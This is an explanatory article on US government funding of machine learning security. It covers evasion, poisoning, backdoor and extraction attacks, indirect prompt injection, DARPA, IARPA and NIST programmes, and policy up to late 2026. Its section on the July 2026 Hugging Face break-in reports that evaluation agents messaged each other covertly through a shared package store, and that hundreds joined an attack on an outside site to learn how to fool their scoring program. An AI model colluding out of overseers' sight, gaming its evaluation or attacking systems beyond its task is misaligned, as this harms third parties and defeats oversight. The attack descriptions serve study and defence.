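# Government-funded research on the security of machine learning as a national infrastructure concern

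## Machine learning security, critical infrastructure and the agencies that pay for research

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To build a model that recognises stop signs, engineers give a training program thousands of labelled photographs, and the program adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its output matches the labels. Engineers don't write the rule the model uses to recognise a stop sign, and it is hard to work out that rule from the parameters. Machine learning security means protecting such a model, and the process that trains it, from people who want to make it fail for their own benefit. Since about 2019, defence and intelligence agencies, especially in the United States, have paid for research on this problem. They argue that power, transport, finance, intelligence and weapons increasingly depend on these models.

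Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. Much of its official vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It excludes inaccuracy that no adversary caused. The taxonomy counts more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

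Hamin (2026) and four co-authors published a draft of a new edition under the same title on 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) announced that the draft focuses on attacks on agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools as well as returning answers. The draft also uses "SI systems", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition has "AI systems". This change follows an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", which the president signed on 29 September, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still using "AI" in December. "SI" in an American government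 document from late 2026 therefore generally means what "AI" meant before the order.

### Attacks on a model that reads road signs

Suppose a carmaker trains a model to classify camera images of road signs as "stop", "give way" or "speed limit 80", for example.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input, such as a road sign, rather than the model itself. If f(x) is the label the model gives to image x, the attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x). The change must stay within some limit, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so that a person would not notice it or would not care. For a digital photograph, the limit might be how much any pixel's value may change; for a metal sign, it might be the area of a sticker. Training calculates how the model's error depends on each parameter and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The attacker uses the same calculus to find how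 the error depends on each pixel, then changes the pixels to increase it. Vassilev and colleagues list well-known cases, including stop signs misclassified as speed limit signs and autonomous vehicles that swerved into oncoming lanes.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker controls part of the training data and adds, for example, photographs of stop signs labelled "speed limit 80". Enough of these will damage the model's overall performance. A more careful attacker tries to make the model misread only a few chosen images, such as those of the sign at one junction, and leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged. If the carmaker's own staff write the labels, the attacker can still alter the pictures, which researchers call clean-label poisoning.

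A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger appears in its input. Suppose an attacker adds a small yellow square to a few hundred training photographs of stop signs and labels them "speed limit 80". The trained model still reads ordinary signs correctly, so the carmaker's acceptance test doesn't reveal the trojan. When someone later puts a yellow sticker on a real stop sign, the model reads it as a speed limit sign. This method requires control of both the training data and the later input, and Vassilev and colleagues find no other class of attack that requires both. But an attacker can also plant a trojan by altering the model's parameters or training code directly, which matters to any company that downloads a ready-made model or pays someone else to train one.

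In model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, the attacker submits a large number of sign images, records the model's answers, and trains a copy on the pairs. The carmaker loses some of the value of its investment, and the attacker can experiment on the copy in private. An attacker could also steal the model by breaking into the carmaker's server and copying the parameter file, but the taxonomy leaves attacks on the surrounding computers to conventional cybersecurity.

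The damage these attacks can do depends on the threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker with full access (a "white-box" attack) has the training data, the design and the parameters, and can calculate the best sticker directly. Few real attackers have this access, but evaluators assume it to see how a system holds up in the worst case. An attacker who can only query the model (one form of "black-box" attack) has to experiment, repeatedly moving the sticker and checking whether the model's confidence in "stop" drops. The attacker can also extract a copy of the model, design the sticker against the copy and try it on the original, since attacks on one model often work on another. Even someone with no access can train a sign reader on public photographs, design a sticker against it and put the sticker on a real sign, or post poisoned photographs where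 the carmaker might collect them. These last two methods are inexpensive but unreliable.

Language model agents are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will process, and the agent carries them out as if its user had given them.

Defences exist for all of these attacks, but many lack a proof of security under stated conditions, which cryptographers can often give for their schemes. Some defences against evasion, called certified defences, do come with a proof that no change to a given image below a set size will alter the model's answer, though in some cases the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. The proof does not cover larger changes or other kinds of change. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in cryptography,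 and that engineers adopt many defences because they appear to work. A new attack can defeat such defences. A buyer can trust an unproven defence only as far as the attacks already tried against it, so it matters a great deal who designs the tests.

### Three purchases under one label

Officials and budget documents use "AI security" for three kinds of work that have little to do with one another. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, has funded all three. Its GARD programme funded research on the security of machine learning, with the aim of making models harder to deceive. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, funded the use of AI for defence, and its teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in ordinary software. DARPA's Semantic Forensics programme funded ways to detect manipulated and machine-generated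 images, video and text, as a defence against people who use AI. A combined "AI security" total for the three would greatly overstate what the government spends on protecting models.

Titles are also an unreliable guide to what a document covers. A June 2026 order with "Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" in its name tells agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of federal information systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

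The label has recently widened further to include AI agents that misbehave without any attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) deals with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. According to a footnote, actions that result from a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor count as instructed, and the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is sensible, though an investigator may not know at first which kind of case it is. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers both kinds, treating attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions all as incidents.

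The categories overlap where defensive tools are themselves machine learning models, as detectors of forged video are, along with many programs that look for malicious software or network intruders. Researchers have demonstrated evasion attacks on malware classifiers and intrusion detectors, so a government that buys more AI for defence also adds models that need protection.

### What counts as critical infrastructure

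The American definition of critical infrastructure dates from October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* defines it as physical or virtual systems and assets that matter so much to the country that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Congress named energy, financial services, water, transport and telecommunications in its findings. The definition is still law, and the government now designates 16 sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

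This wording defines critical infrastructure by the consequences of losing it. A model that a grid operator relied on to balance supply and demand might qualify, because its failure could interrupt the power supply, but a sign-reading model in one car would not. The test has been awkward to apply, and an official's description of a system as critical infrastructure does not by itself show that much depends on it. The Congressional Research Service recounts how the federal database of important assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks.

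The UK government defines critical national infrastructure as the assets, systems, networks, processes and essential workers whose loss or compromise could do major harm to the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services, or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. The definition appears on the *Contact Us* page of the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on physical and personnel security. A lead department for each sector decides what qualifies. The sectors include energy, finance, transport and, since 2024, data centres, which the government describes as on an equal footing with water and energy.

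The British wording arguably suits machine learning better. A model with a trojan in it keeps running and is usually right, so it is neither incapacitated nor destroyed. "Compromise" and "integrity" describe that condition directly. Under the American text, one has to argue that the model's wrong answers lead to the failure of some larger system, which is easier when the result is a blackout than when it is a slow bias in a bank's risk estimates.

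### The agencies

DARPA exists to fund research that might give the American military a large advantage, and its programmes have fixed end dates. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does much the same for the intelligence agencies, and its best-known programme in this field is TrojAI, on hidden backdoors. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, gives grants mainly to universities, largely for questions that the researchers themselves propose, and outside scientists review the proposals.

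NIST, part of the Commerce Department, describes its AI work as research, testing, guidelines and standards in *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page it revised the day after the September 2026 order. Its guidance on adversarial machine learning is voluntary. Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests advanced models and deals with the companies that make them. In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA call it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

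The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center is now called the "Super Intelligence Security Center". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018, coordinates protection across the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, mostly through voluntary partnerships with the private companies that own much of that infrastructure. CISA may now be a less effective channel for research results. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2025 the administration ended the legal framework for confidential talks with those companies and moved to hand most of the work to the states.

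### How a DARPA-style programme runs

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It hires programme managers, typically scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or the military, for terms of a few years. A manager with an idea for a programme has to persuade the agency to back it, customarily by answering a list of questions written by George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s. They include what the manager is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in the approach, who cares, what it will cost, and how progress and final success will be tested.

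If the agency goes ahead with the idea, it publishes a solicitation that describes the problem, splits it into technical areas, and sets a schedule and measures of success. For a programme on sign readers that resist stickers, one area might cover new defences, another the theory of why the attacks work, and another the testing. The solicitation would also define the threat model, including how big the sticker may be, whether the attacker can query the model, and whether the attacker knows which defence is in place. The attacker's knowledge matters because a defence can score very well against an attacker who doesn't know about it but fail badly against one who does.

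Universities and companies then submit proposals, often as joint teams. Government reviewers judge each one against published criteria, usually technical merit, relevance to the agency's mission, and cost. The manager tends to fund several teams with competing approaches, expecting some to fail. The winners, called "performers", sign contracts or agreements that specify what they must deliver and when.

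A programme commonly lasts three to five years, in phases of one or two years each, and its targets get harder over time. In the imaginary sign programme, teams might need 70 per cent accuracy on stickered signs by the end of the first phase and 90 per cent by the end of the last, without losing more than two percentage points of accuracy on clean ones. Between phases, the manager can continue a team's work, redirect it or end it. An NSF grant holder has far more freedom to pursue unexpected results.

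A separate test and evaluation team, often from a government laboratory or a non-profit research centre, assesses the performers' work. It withholds a set of images from the performers and runs the same attacks against every submission. Some programmes add a red team that can invent new attacks, which is close to essential for machine learning because performers soon start training against a fixed set. The testers are independent of the performers but not of the sponsor, because the same programme pays both and its manager has chosen what the testers measure.

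The last stage is transition, when DARPA hands the result to somebody who will use it. DARPA does not operate power stations or sell cars, so it needs a military service, another agency or a company to take on the work, and managers start looking for one well before the programme ends. Sometimes the handover is just a release of the code for anyone to use. A programme can meet all its targets and still have no practical effect, because the organisation that might adopt the result has to find its own money, which in the military usually has to come from a budget drawn up years ahead.

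## Why defence agencies call machine learning flaws an infrastructure problem

Calling machine learning flaws a national infrastructure concern implies that an attack on a model could hurt people who never bought or used one. An intelligence agency doesn't need to claim that much to spend its own budget on research that protects its image classifiers from tampering. The argument for the broader claim has four parts. Models are entering essential services and weapons. Many of the organisations that run them rely on the same few base models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) and the same public datasets. Buyers can't inspect what they buy, and they spend too little on security because other people would bear part of the loss. Finally, hostile states have a motive to attack.

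### Models in essential services and weapons

The government's own orders are making machine learning part of the infrastructure for weapons and intelligence. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It directs military and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced commercial models "without delay", and the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Army's Project Griffin aims to have AI agents read the feeds from the Army's network sensors and act against intruders automatically.

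There is less civilian evidence. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced models "where appropriate". That would put models on a utility's computers, but not in the systems that control the grid.

American law defines critical infrastructure by the consequences of losing it, so widespread use of machine learning doesn't by itself make its flaws an infrastructure problem. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists options for policymakers. One is a fallback for critical cybersecurity functions, such as a rule-based tool or manual procedure that takes over when an AI system fails. An operator with a working fallback can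 keep its service running when its model fails. The case for treating these flaws as an infrastructure problem therefore depends on how many essential services run a model without a working fallback, and neither the June order nor the memorandum gives a figure.

### Fifty operators and one model

Suppose fifty electricity companies each use a model to balance supply and demand, and each company faces a 1 per cent chance of a model failure in any year. The expected number of failures is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years. This average is the same whether the companies use fifty independent models or all share the same one.

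With fifty independent models, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is 0.01⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Even five or more failures in a year would happen only about once in 7,000 years. If the companies share one model that fails for everyone or for no one, the chance that all fifty fail in a given year is 1 per cent. Yet the shared model looks safer most of the time, because it produces no failures in 99 years out of 100, while fifty independent models produce at least one failure in about 40 years out of 100.

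If fifty simultaneous failures do exactly fifty times the damage of one, shared and independent models are equally bad on average. But simultaneous failures can do more damage than that, because a company in trouble can't borrow power and repair crews from neighbours that are in trouble too. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, N, and a single failure counts as 1, the expected damage is E[N²]. This comes to about 0.75 for the independent models and 0.01 × 50² = 25 for the shared one, which is about 34 times as high.

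Under the same assumption about damage, sharing would be the better choice if the shared model had a yearly failure rate of about 0.03 per cent or less, compared with 1 per cent for the separate ones. That rate may be achievable for accidental faults, because a large developer can afford testing that a rural utility can't, and can repair a flaw once for everybody. It is harder to guarantee against a deliberate attacker, who will put more effort into a model that fifty companies use.

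Real cases lie between the two extremes. Operators adapt a base model with their own data, which may or may not remove a flaw. Separately trained models are not fully independent either, because an attack on one often works on another and developers collect much of the same public data. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a report on research priorities, describes guaranteeing the integrity of internet-scale training data as "likely intractable". It also notes that a very small, constant number of manipulated files can be enough to plant a backdoor. If that number stays constant as datasets grow, a larger dataset gives no added protection, and one set of poisoned web pages could reach several developers at once.

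The federal documents give little information about how many operators share a model. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and directs agencies to bring in models from several companies. This requirement seems mainly meant to protect agencies from a supplier that withdraws or degrades its product. Using several vendors does that well, but it protects against a hidden flaw only if their models don't all have it. The memorandum also directs agencies to set up joint exchanges for data and models, which would save work but also spread any flaw from one agency to the next.

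### Who can inspect a model, and who pays when it fails

The best-supported part of the argument is that models are hard to inspect, since a model with a trojan can pass a buyer's acceptance test. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration's AI strategy, acknowledges that technologists often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, and that this makes such models hard to use in defence, as Breaking Defense reported. DARPA wants research that makes it possible to verify the answers to questions people ask before deploying an AI system, such as what exactly is running and what has changed since the last version.

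Companies can underinvest in protecting their models when other people bear most of the losses from a failure. Suppose a utility faces a 1 per cent yearly chance of a model failure that would cost $500 million, with $50 million falling on the company and the rest on its customers. Removing the risk is worth $5 million a year to everyone together but only $500,000 a year to the company. If protection costs $1 million a year, the company will decline to buy it because it would spend more than it expects to save.

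Direct evidence that this happens is sparse. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it, delivered its final report. The chapter *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* called the protection of AI systems an "afterthought" in engineering and cited a survey in which three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine learning. The sample is small, and the other organisations may have lacked tools because they were unaware of the problem or because few products were on the market, rather than because they had calculated who would bear the loss. *The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, 2019) reported Jason Matheny's estimate that under 1 per cent of AI spending addresses such weaknesses, but this estimate doesn't show which explanation is right either.

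DARPA gives a different reason for public funding, arguing that companies neglect national security problems such as certification, or operation alongside old military equipment, because these lack "immediate commercial payoff". This argument is about a small market and doesn't depend on harm to third parties. A buyer as large as the Pentagon could also write its requirements into contracts. The June memorandum does some of this. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system or materially change it without the government's approval.

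However, contracts and liability rules work only when the supplier knows how to comply. A contract cannot get a vendor to prove that a model contains no trojan if nobody knows how to prove it. Research is the appropriate remedy, and once someone has published a method, every operator can use it. For weaknesses that companies already know how to fix, shared losses are at least as good an argument for regulation as for grants.

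### The motive to attack

A government willing to sabotage a power station would have the same reasons to sabotage a model that the station depended on, but this motive does little to show which method it would choose. Poisoning a dataset may take years to have any effect, because someone has to train a model on the data and deploy it, whereas a stolen password may work the same day. The infrastructure argument therefore holds only if attacks on models sometimes take less effort than the alternatives or are harder to detect. Trojans seem most likely to meet this condition, because they can stay dormant until a crisis and the failure may then look like an accident. IARPA's TrojAI programme includes a power-outage scenario.

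The June memorandum gives some idea of what officials fear. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) summarises its security aim as protection against foreign theft and manipulation, but the only specific technique it names is "malicious distillation attacks". Distillation means stealing a model by training a copy on its answers, and the thief wants the copy to work well. Such theft hurts the developer and may help a rival army, but it doesn't disrupt infrastructure such as the power supply.

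### Recommendations and risk assessments, 2021 to 2024

The commissioners wrote in 2021 that "AI systems represent a new target for attack", and that attacks on commercial machine learning were already happening. The chapter listed five threats: attacks on AI systems, propaganda, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyberattacks and engineered diseases. In the last four, somebody uses AI or data against people or computers. The commissioners recommended that every agency work out how an adversary could attack its main AI systems, and that the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence consider forming red teams to serve many AI projects.

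These recommendations were not binding. The commissioners complained of inadequate investment in protecting AI systems, but the extra DARPA money they requested in the chapter was for research on detecting disinformation and proving where images and video come from. DARPA's GARD programme and IARPA's TrojAI were already running by then, so the commission's report can't be why either began.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order applied the argument to civilian infrastructure. It gave the agencies responsible for each sector 90 days to assess how using AI might make infrastructure more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and required them to repeat the assessment every year. The provision funded assessments but no research. GAO reviewed the first round in *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2024) and found that none of the assessments fully measured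 both how much harm a risk could do and how likely it was, the two quantities most important to the infrastructure argument.

In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. It distinguishes attacks that use AI, attacks that target AI systems, and failures of design and implementation, which later documents often conflate. It recommends measures for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government bodies. The framework was voluntary and included no research funding. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, so presidential policy no longer required the annual assessments.

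### What became of the Action Plan's programme

The Action Plan of July 2025 went further than its predecessors by proposing a research programme. DARPA was to lead it, working with the NSF and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The programme would cover interpretability, which tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, AI control, which aims to keep a system within the limits its operators have set, and adversarial robustness, which is the ability to withstand deliberate attack.

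DARPA launched AI Forge on 1 June 2026. Eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies had met in January to agree on its research problems. DARPA then published fifteen problems, five for each of three subjects. The five on robustness belong most clearly to machine learning security. They cover poisoned training data, attackers that adapt as they probe a system, groups of agents in which one has been subverted, models that keep learning after deployment, and credible ways to measure all this. DARPA holds that the military benefit of models that keep learning outweighs the risk that an enemy could feed them corrupted data in the field, so it assumes the military will adopt them and asks researchers to make them safe enough.

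*AI Forge Program* (2026), a DARPA request for information, describes university-led projects that last up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year. Five awards would cost roughly $4 million to $15 million, a modest sum. DARPA wanted participants to share what they invent, preferably under open-source licences, which fits the argument that security research benefits everyone. It also expected to limit key researchers to American citizens and permanent residents, which would exclude many people who work in the field.

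DARPA's *AI Forge* web page reports nearly 130 responses from universities and says that a non-profit will administer the forum that funds the projects. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* says the first cycle had closed by August. A later GovSignals page, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, describes a second cycle that adds a fourth subject, assurance, and promises a new schedule for 23 October. Neither page names a funded project. More than a year after the Action Plan, the proposal had become a programme with a research agenda, but its public pages reported no results.

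### The order and the memorandum of June 2026

The order of 2 June and the memorandum of 5 June use much of the same vocabulary but deal with different problems.

The order is mostly about using AI to attack or defend computers. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described it as an attempt to strengthen cyber defences after Anthropic's Mythos and similar models had exposed serious vulnerabilities. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the same reason, saying that such models can find unknown flaws and write working attacks with little human help. Stassis's *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, also called the weaponisation of models concerning.

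Under the order, the Treasury must form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The NSA director uses a classified test to decide which models have dangerous hacking skills, and their developers may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, doubted that this would change much, noting that most major developers had already agreed to government testing. Wang (2026), writing in a Chinese military newspaper, interpreted the order much as the American commentators did. His article, *美发布新版人工智能行政令* ("US issues new version of AI executive order"), describes a narrowing of AI policy to cybersecurity and the defence of infrastructure.

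The order addresses research in one sentence, which requires the budget office to determine whether any existing grant programme has money for applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". Because the order is about software flaws, the phrase probably means using AI to find software flaws, though it could mean finding flaws in AI. The order provides no new money for either.

The memorandum is stronger on the security of models themselves. It defines "AI security" as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems from design through deployment, which is close to what researchers mean by machine learning security. Agencies must prioritise research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. The NSA's AI Security Center and its partners are to work with willing companies, and may support joint security research "that the private sector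 cannot undertake alone". Officials had 120 days to draft baseline security practices and standard test methods. The memorandum also calls for a test range for national security uses of AI.

The memorandum names no sum for any of this. The test range and the general work on capabilities are "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress has to provide the money. The memorandum covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security systems, so it gives little attention to infrastructure outside government. It deals with attacks on models but leaves out most utilities and hospitals, while the document that does cover them barely mentions such attacks. The argument that flawed models endanger civilian infrastructure had clearer official backing in 2024 than after June 2026.

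### Recorded attacks on deployed models

Defence agencies could cite some public cases of hostile states and criminals corrupting models, though most differ from the attacks in the research literature.

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson, Dambra and colleagues, 2022) contrasts real attacks with the evasion attacks that researchers study most, which use calculus to compute gradients. One of its case studies concerns a commercial system that uses machine learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. Criminals fooled the model with simple tricks such as blurring or cropping the company's logo, and they didn't need any of the mathematics. The paper concludes that security staff had reason to give academic attacks a low priority. It calls on researchers to count what an attack costs and to consider the whole system around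 the model.

ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. NSCAI cited ATLAS's predecessor as evidence that firms and researchers had documented such attacks. Many ATLAS entries are demonstrations by researchers or red teams. One of the clearest crimes it lists is a fraud in China, where two people used manipulated video to get through a tax authority's facial recognition check and then issued false invoices worth about $77 million. The model was again the target, but the fraud threatened revenue rather than the supply of an essential service.

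Attacks on machine learning that work in demonstrations often fail in ordinary conditions. Dakota Digital Academy describes a sweater whose pattern, from work by Zuxuan Wu and Tom Goldstein, hides the wearer from object-recognition systems. The sweater works in controlled settings but is generally ineffective against real surveillance.

GAO's November 2026 assessment gives two recent examples, both of attackers using AI as a tool. In February, a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services to run a wide campaign with stolen passwords against devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. In June, investigators found that someone had used AI agents to test malicious code against security products and refine it until it escaped detection. The second case may also have been an attack on machine learning, because many security products contain machine learning classifiers. A program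 that keeps altering malware until a classifier passes it is carrying out an evasion attack by trial and error.

GAO was studying AI in cyberattack and defence, so its choice of examples isn't evidence that attacks on models are rare. Other gaps in the record also favour the agencies' position, since the victim of a good trojan may never discover it, and a company that does find one may prefer not to disclose it. Still, the recorded attacks on deployed models are mostly low-effort evasions of filters and identity checks. An attack in which a hostile state poisons a model and so interrupts an essential service is still hypothetical.

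### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most prominent AI security incident of 2026 happened in July and involved no hostile state or criminal. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents try to break into target programs through a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some found traces of others in a shared store of software packages and began using the store to post messages to each other.

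*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the very long transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers share models and datasets. The agents seem to have joined mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it, even though they recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its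 agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

AI was the attacker here, and the defences that failed were conventional ones such as isolation and access control. A model that resisted every sticker and poisoned photograph would not have prevented it. The incident still bears on the argument about shared models, because an intruder at a site from which many organisations download models might be able to replace one with a version containing a trojan. Wijk and colleagues found a different motive in this case, but they showed that such a site can be attacked at scale.

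Officials then focused more on protecting infrastructure from AI. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by early August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while members of Congress criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". NIST, the NSA and CISA issued their guidance on control incidents in October.

The move had begun before July, however. The June order already treated capable models as a danger to other people's computers. In its first research agenda, also from June, AI Forge asked for sandboxes (sealed environments for running software) on the assumption that the agent inside might not be trustworthy. Five of that agenda's fifteen problems concerned adversarial robustness. In the second cycle, two of nine do, and three concern control, including a new one on AI systems that carry out research by themselves. These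 counts do not measure funding, but they suggest that a smaller part of the agenda now concerns human attackers who corrupt models.

Both concerns apply to agents that defend networks. Lawrence quoted an Army official as saying that many vulnerable agents would make matters worse, "because if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". An agent with permission to block traffic and change settings is useful for defence, but it could also cause accidents and is an attractive target.

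### Threat inflation and the case for starting early

Scholars of security politics criticised this kind of argument before anyone applied it to machine learning. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) examines how officials turn computer problems into matters of national security. These officials describe failures spreading from one network to the power supply, the banks and the whole society, although no such disaster has happened. They connect this threat to the everyday experience of computer users. They also present the subject as so technical that only experts can judge it, which removes it from political debate.

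The case for machine learning security is similar. The shared-model example above is a chain of this kind, and its conclusion is only as reliable as the 1 per cent figure, which is invented. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI may be the most important AI battlefront* calls the threats "insidious" and the national security implications "particularly alarming", but acknowledges that attackers have exploited the vulnerabilities only in some cases.

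*Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) compared warnings about cyberwar with the claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. It argued that in both cases officials asked the public to trust evidence it couldn't see, and contractors and agencies stood to gain from the alarm. It called on the government to declassify its evidence and to stop grouping crime, espionage and sabotage under one heading. Both complaints apply in 2026, because the June order has a classified test for dangerous models, the memorandum has a classified annex, and "AI security" covers at least three kinds of work.

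The agencies reply that research has to start before attacks are common. NSCAI wrote in 2021 that the country was only on the "front edge" of the phenomenon. A DARPA programme takes three to five years, adoption takes longer, and a power company may keep equipment for decades, so an agency that waited for the first poisoned grid model would start at least several years too late. Starting early also costs little. If a failure shared by many operators would cost $5 billion, a $15 million programme would pay for itself by cutting the chance of that failure by 0.3 percentage points in a single year, or by 0.03 points a year for ten years.

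That reply works well as a defence of spending on this scale, but less well as a defence of any particular research agenda, because early research can prepare for the wrong attack. Much of the field's early work concerned small changes to photographs, whereas DARPA now writes that attackers also exploit generative models and the tools that agents use. The reply would also justify the same spending every year, whether or not attacks had appeared, so it can't help a budget official decide when to spend more or less. Better records of attacks on deployed models would help. So would risk assessments that measure likelihood as well as harm, which the agencies had not managed to produce when GAO looked in 2024.

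## University grants before 2019

When DARPA and IARPA opened their programmes around 2019, researchers had been publishing attacks on machine learning for about fifteen years. Most of the early papers end with a note acknowledging the funders. These notes and the dates give a fair idea of whether public money created the field or arrived after it had formed.

### The Navy's learning detector

The American military first funded statistical learning as a way to protect computers. Pearson's textbook chapter *A Historical Perspective* begins in 1980, when James P. Anderson suggested in a report for a classified customer that logs of users' actions on a computer could reveal misuse. In 1985 the US Navy funded SRI International, a research institute in California, to build a prototype, the Intrusion Detection Expert System (IDES). Dorothy Denning, then at SRI, published the theory at a conference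 in 1986 and as a journal article, "An Intrusion-Detection Model", in 1987.

Denning assumed that an intruder would use an account differently from its owner. The system therefore builds a statistical profile of each user from the logs. One of her tests raises an alarm when some measure, such as files opened per day, is more than d standard deviations from the user's mean. If the user's habits stay the same, Chebyshev's inequality limits false alarms to at most 1/d² of observations, or 6.25 per cent for d = 4. For a user who opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the alarm would sound above 80.

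Detectors that learned normal behaviour were attractive because nobody had to describe an attack in advance. Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues (1988), who built IDES, reported that it kept learning users' habits over time. An intruder can exploit this by opening 45 files a day one month and 55 the next, gradually raising the mean until 200 looks normal, which is a poisoning attack on the detector. But the Navy was paying for the use of learning in defence, and research on how to deceive such detectors came later.

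### Spam filtering as a game

Junk email gave researchers an easy way to study deception, because spammers were already practicing it and the data were public. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between a spammer and a naive Bayes filter, the standard type at the time. The filter scores each word w as log[P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate)], adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer won't remove the sales pitch but can add words with negative scores. If a message is 12 points over the threshold and each added word takes off 1.5, eight words will get it through.

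In the experiment, the spammer lost one point for each added word and gained 20 for each message that got through. The test data were 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, but it missed all 481 once the spammer added words. A second filter, which computed how a rational spammer would disguise each message, missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the second filter missed 164 messages and the ordinary filter missed 408.

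These results make the defence look better than it would be in practice, because the second filter knew the spammer's costs and method exactly. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, with a heavy penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) objected that real attackers don't have perfect knowledge of the filter either, and showed how an attacker could learn enough about a simple filter by querying it.

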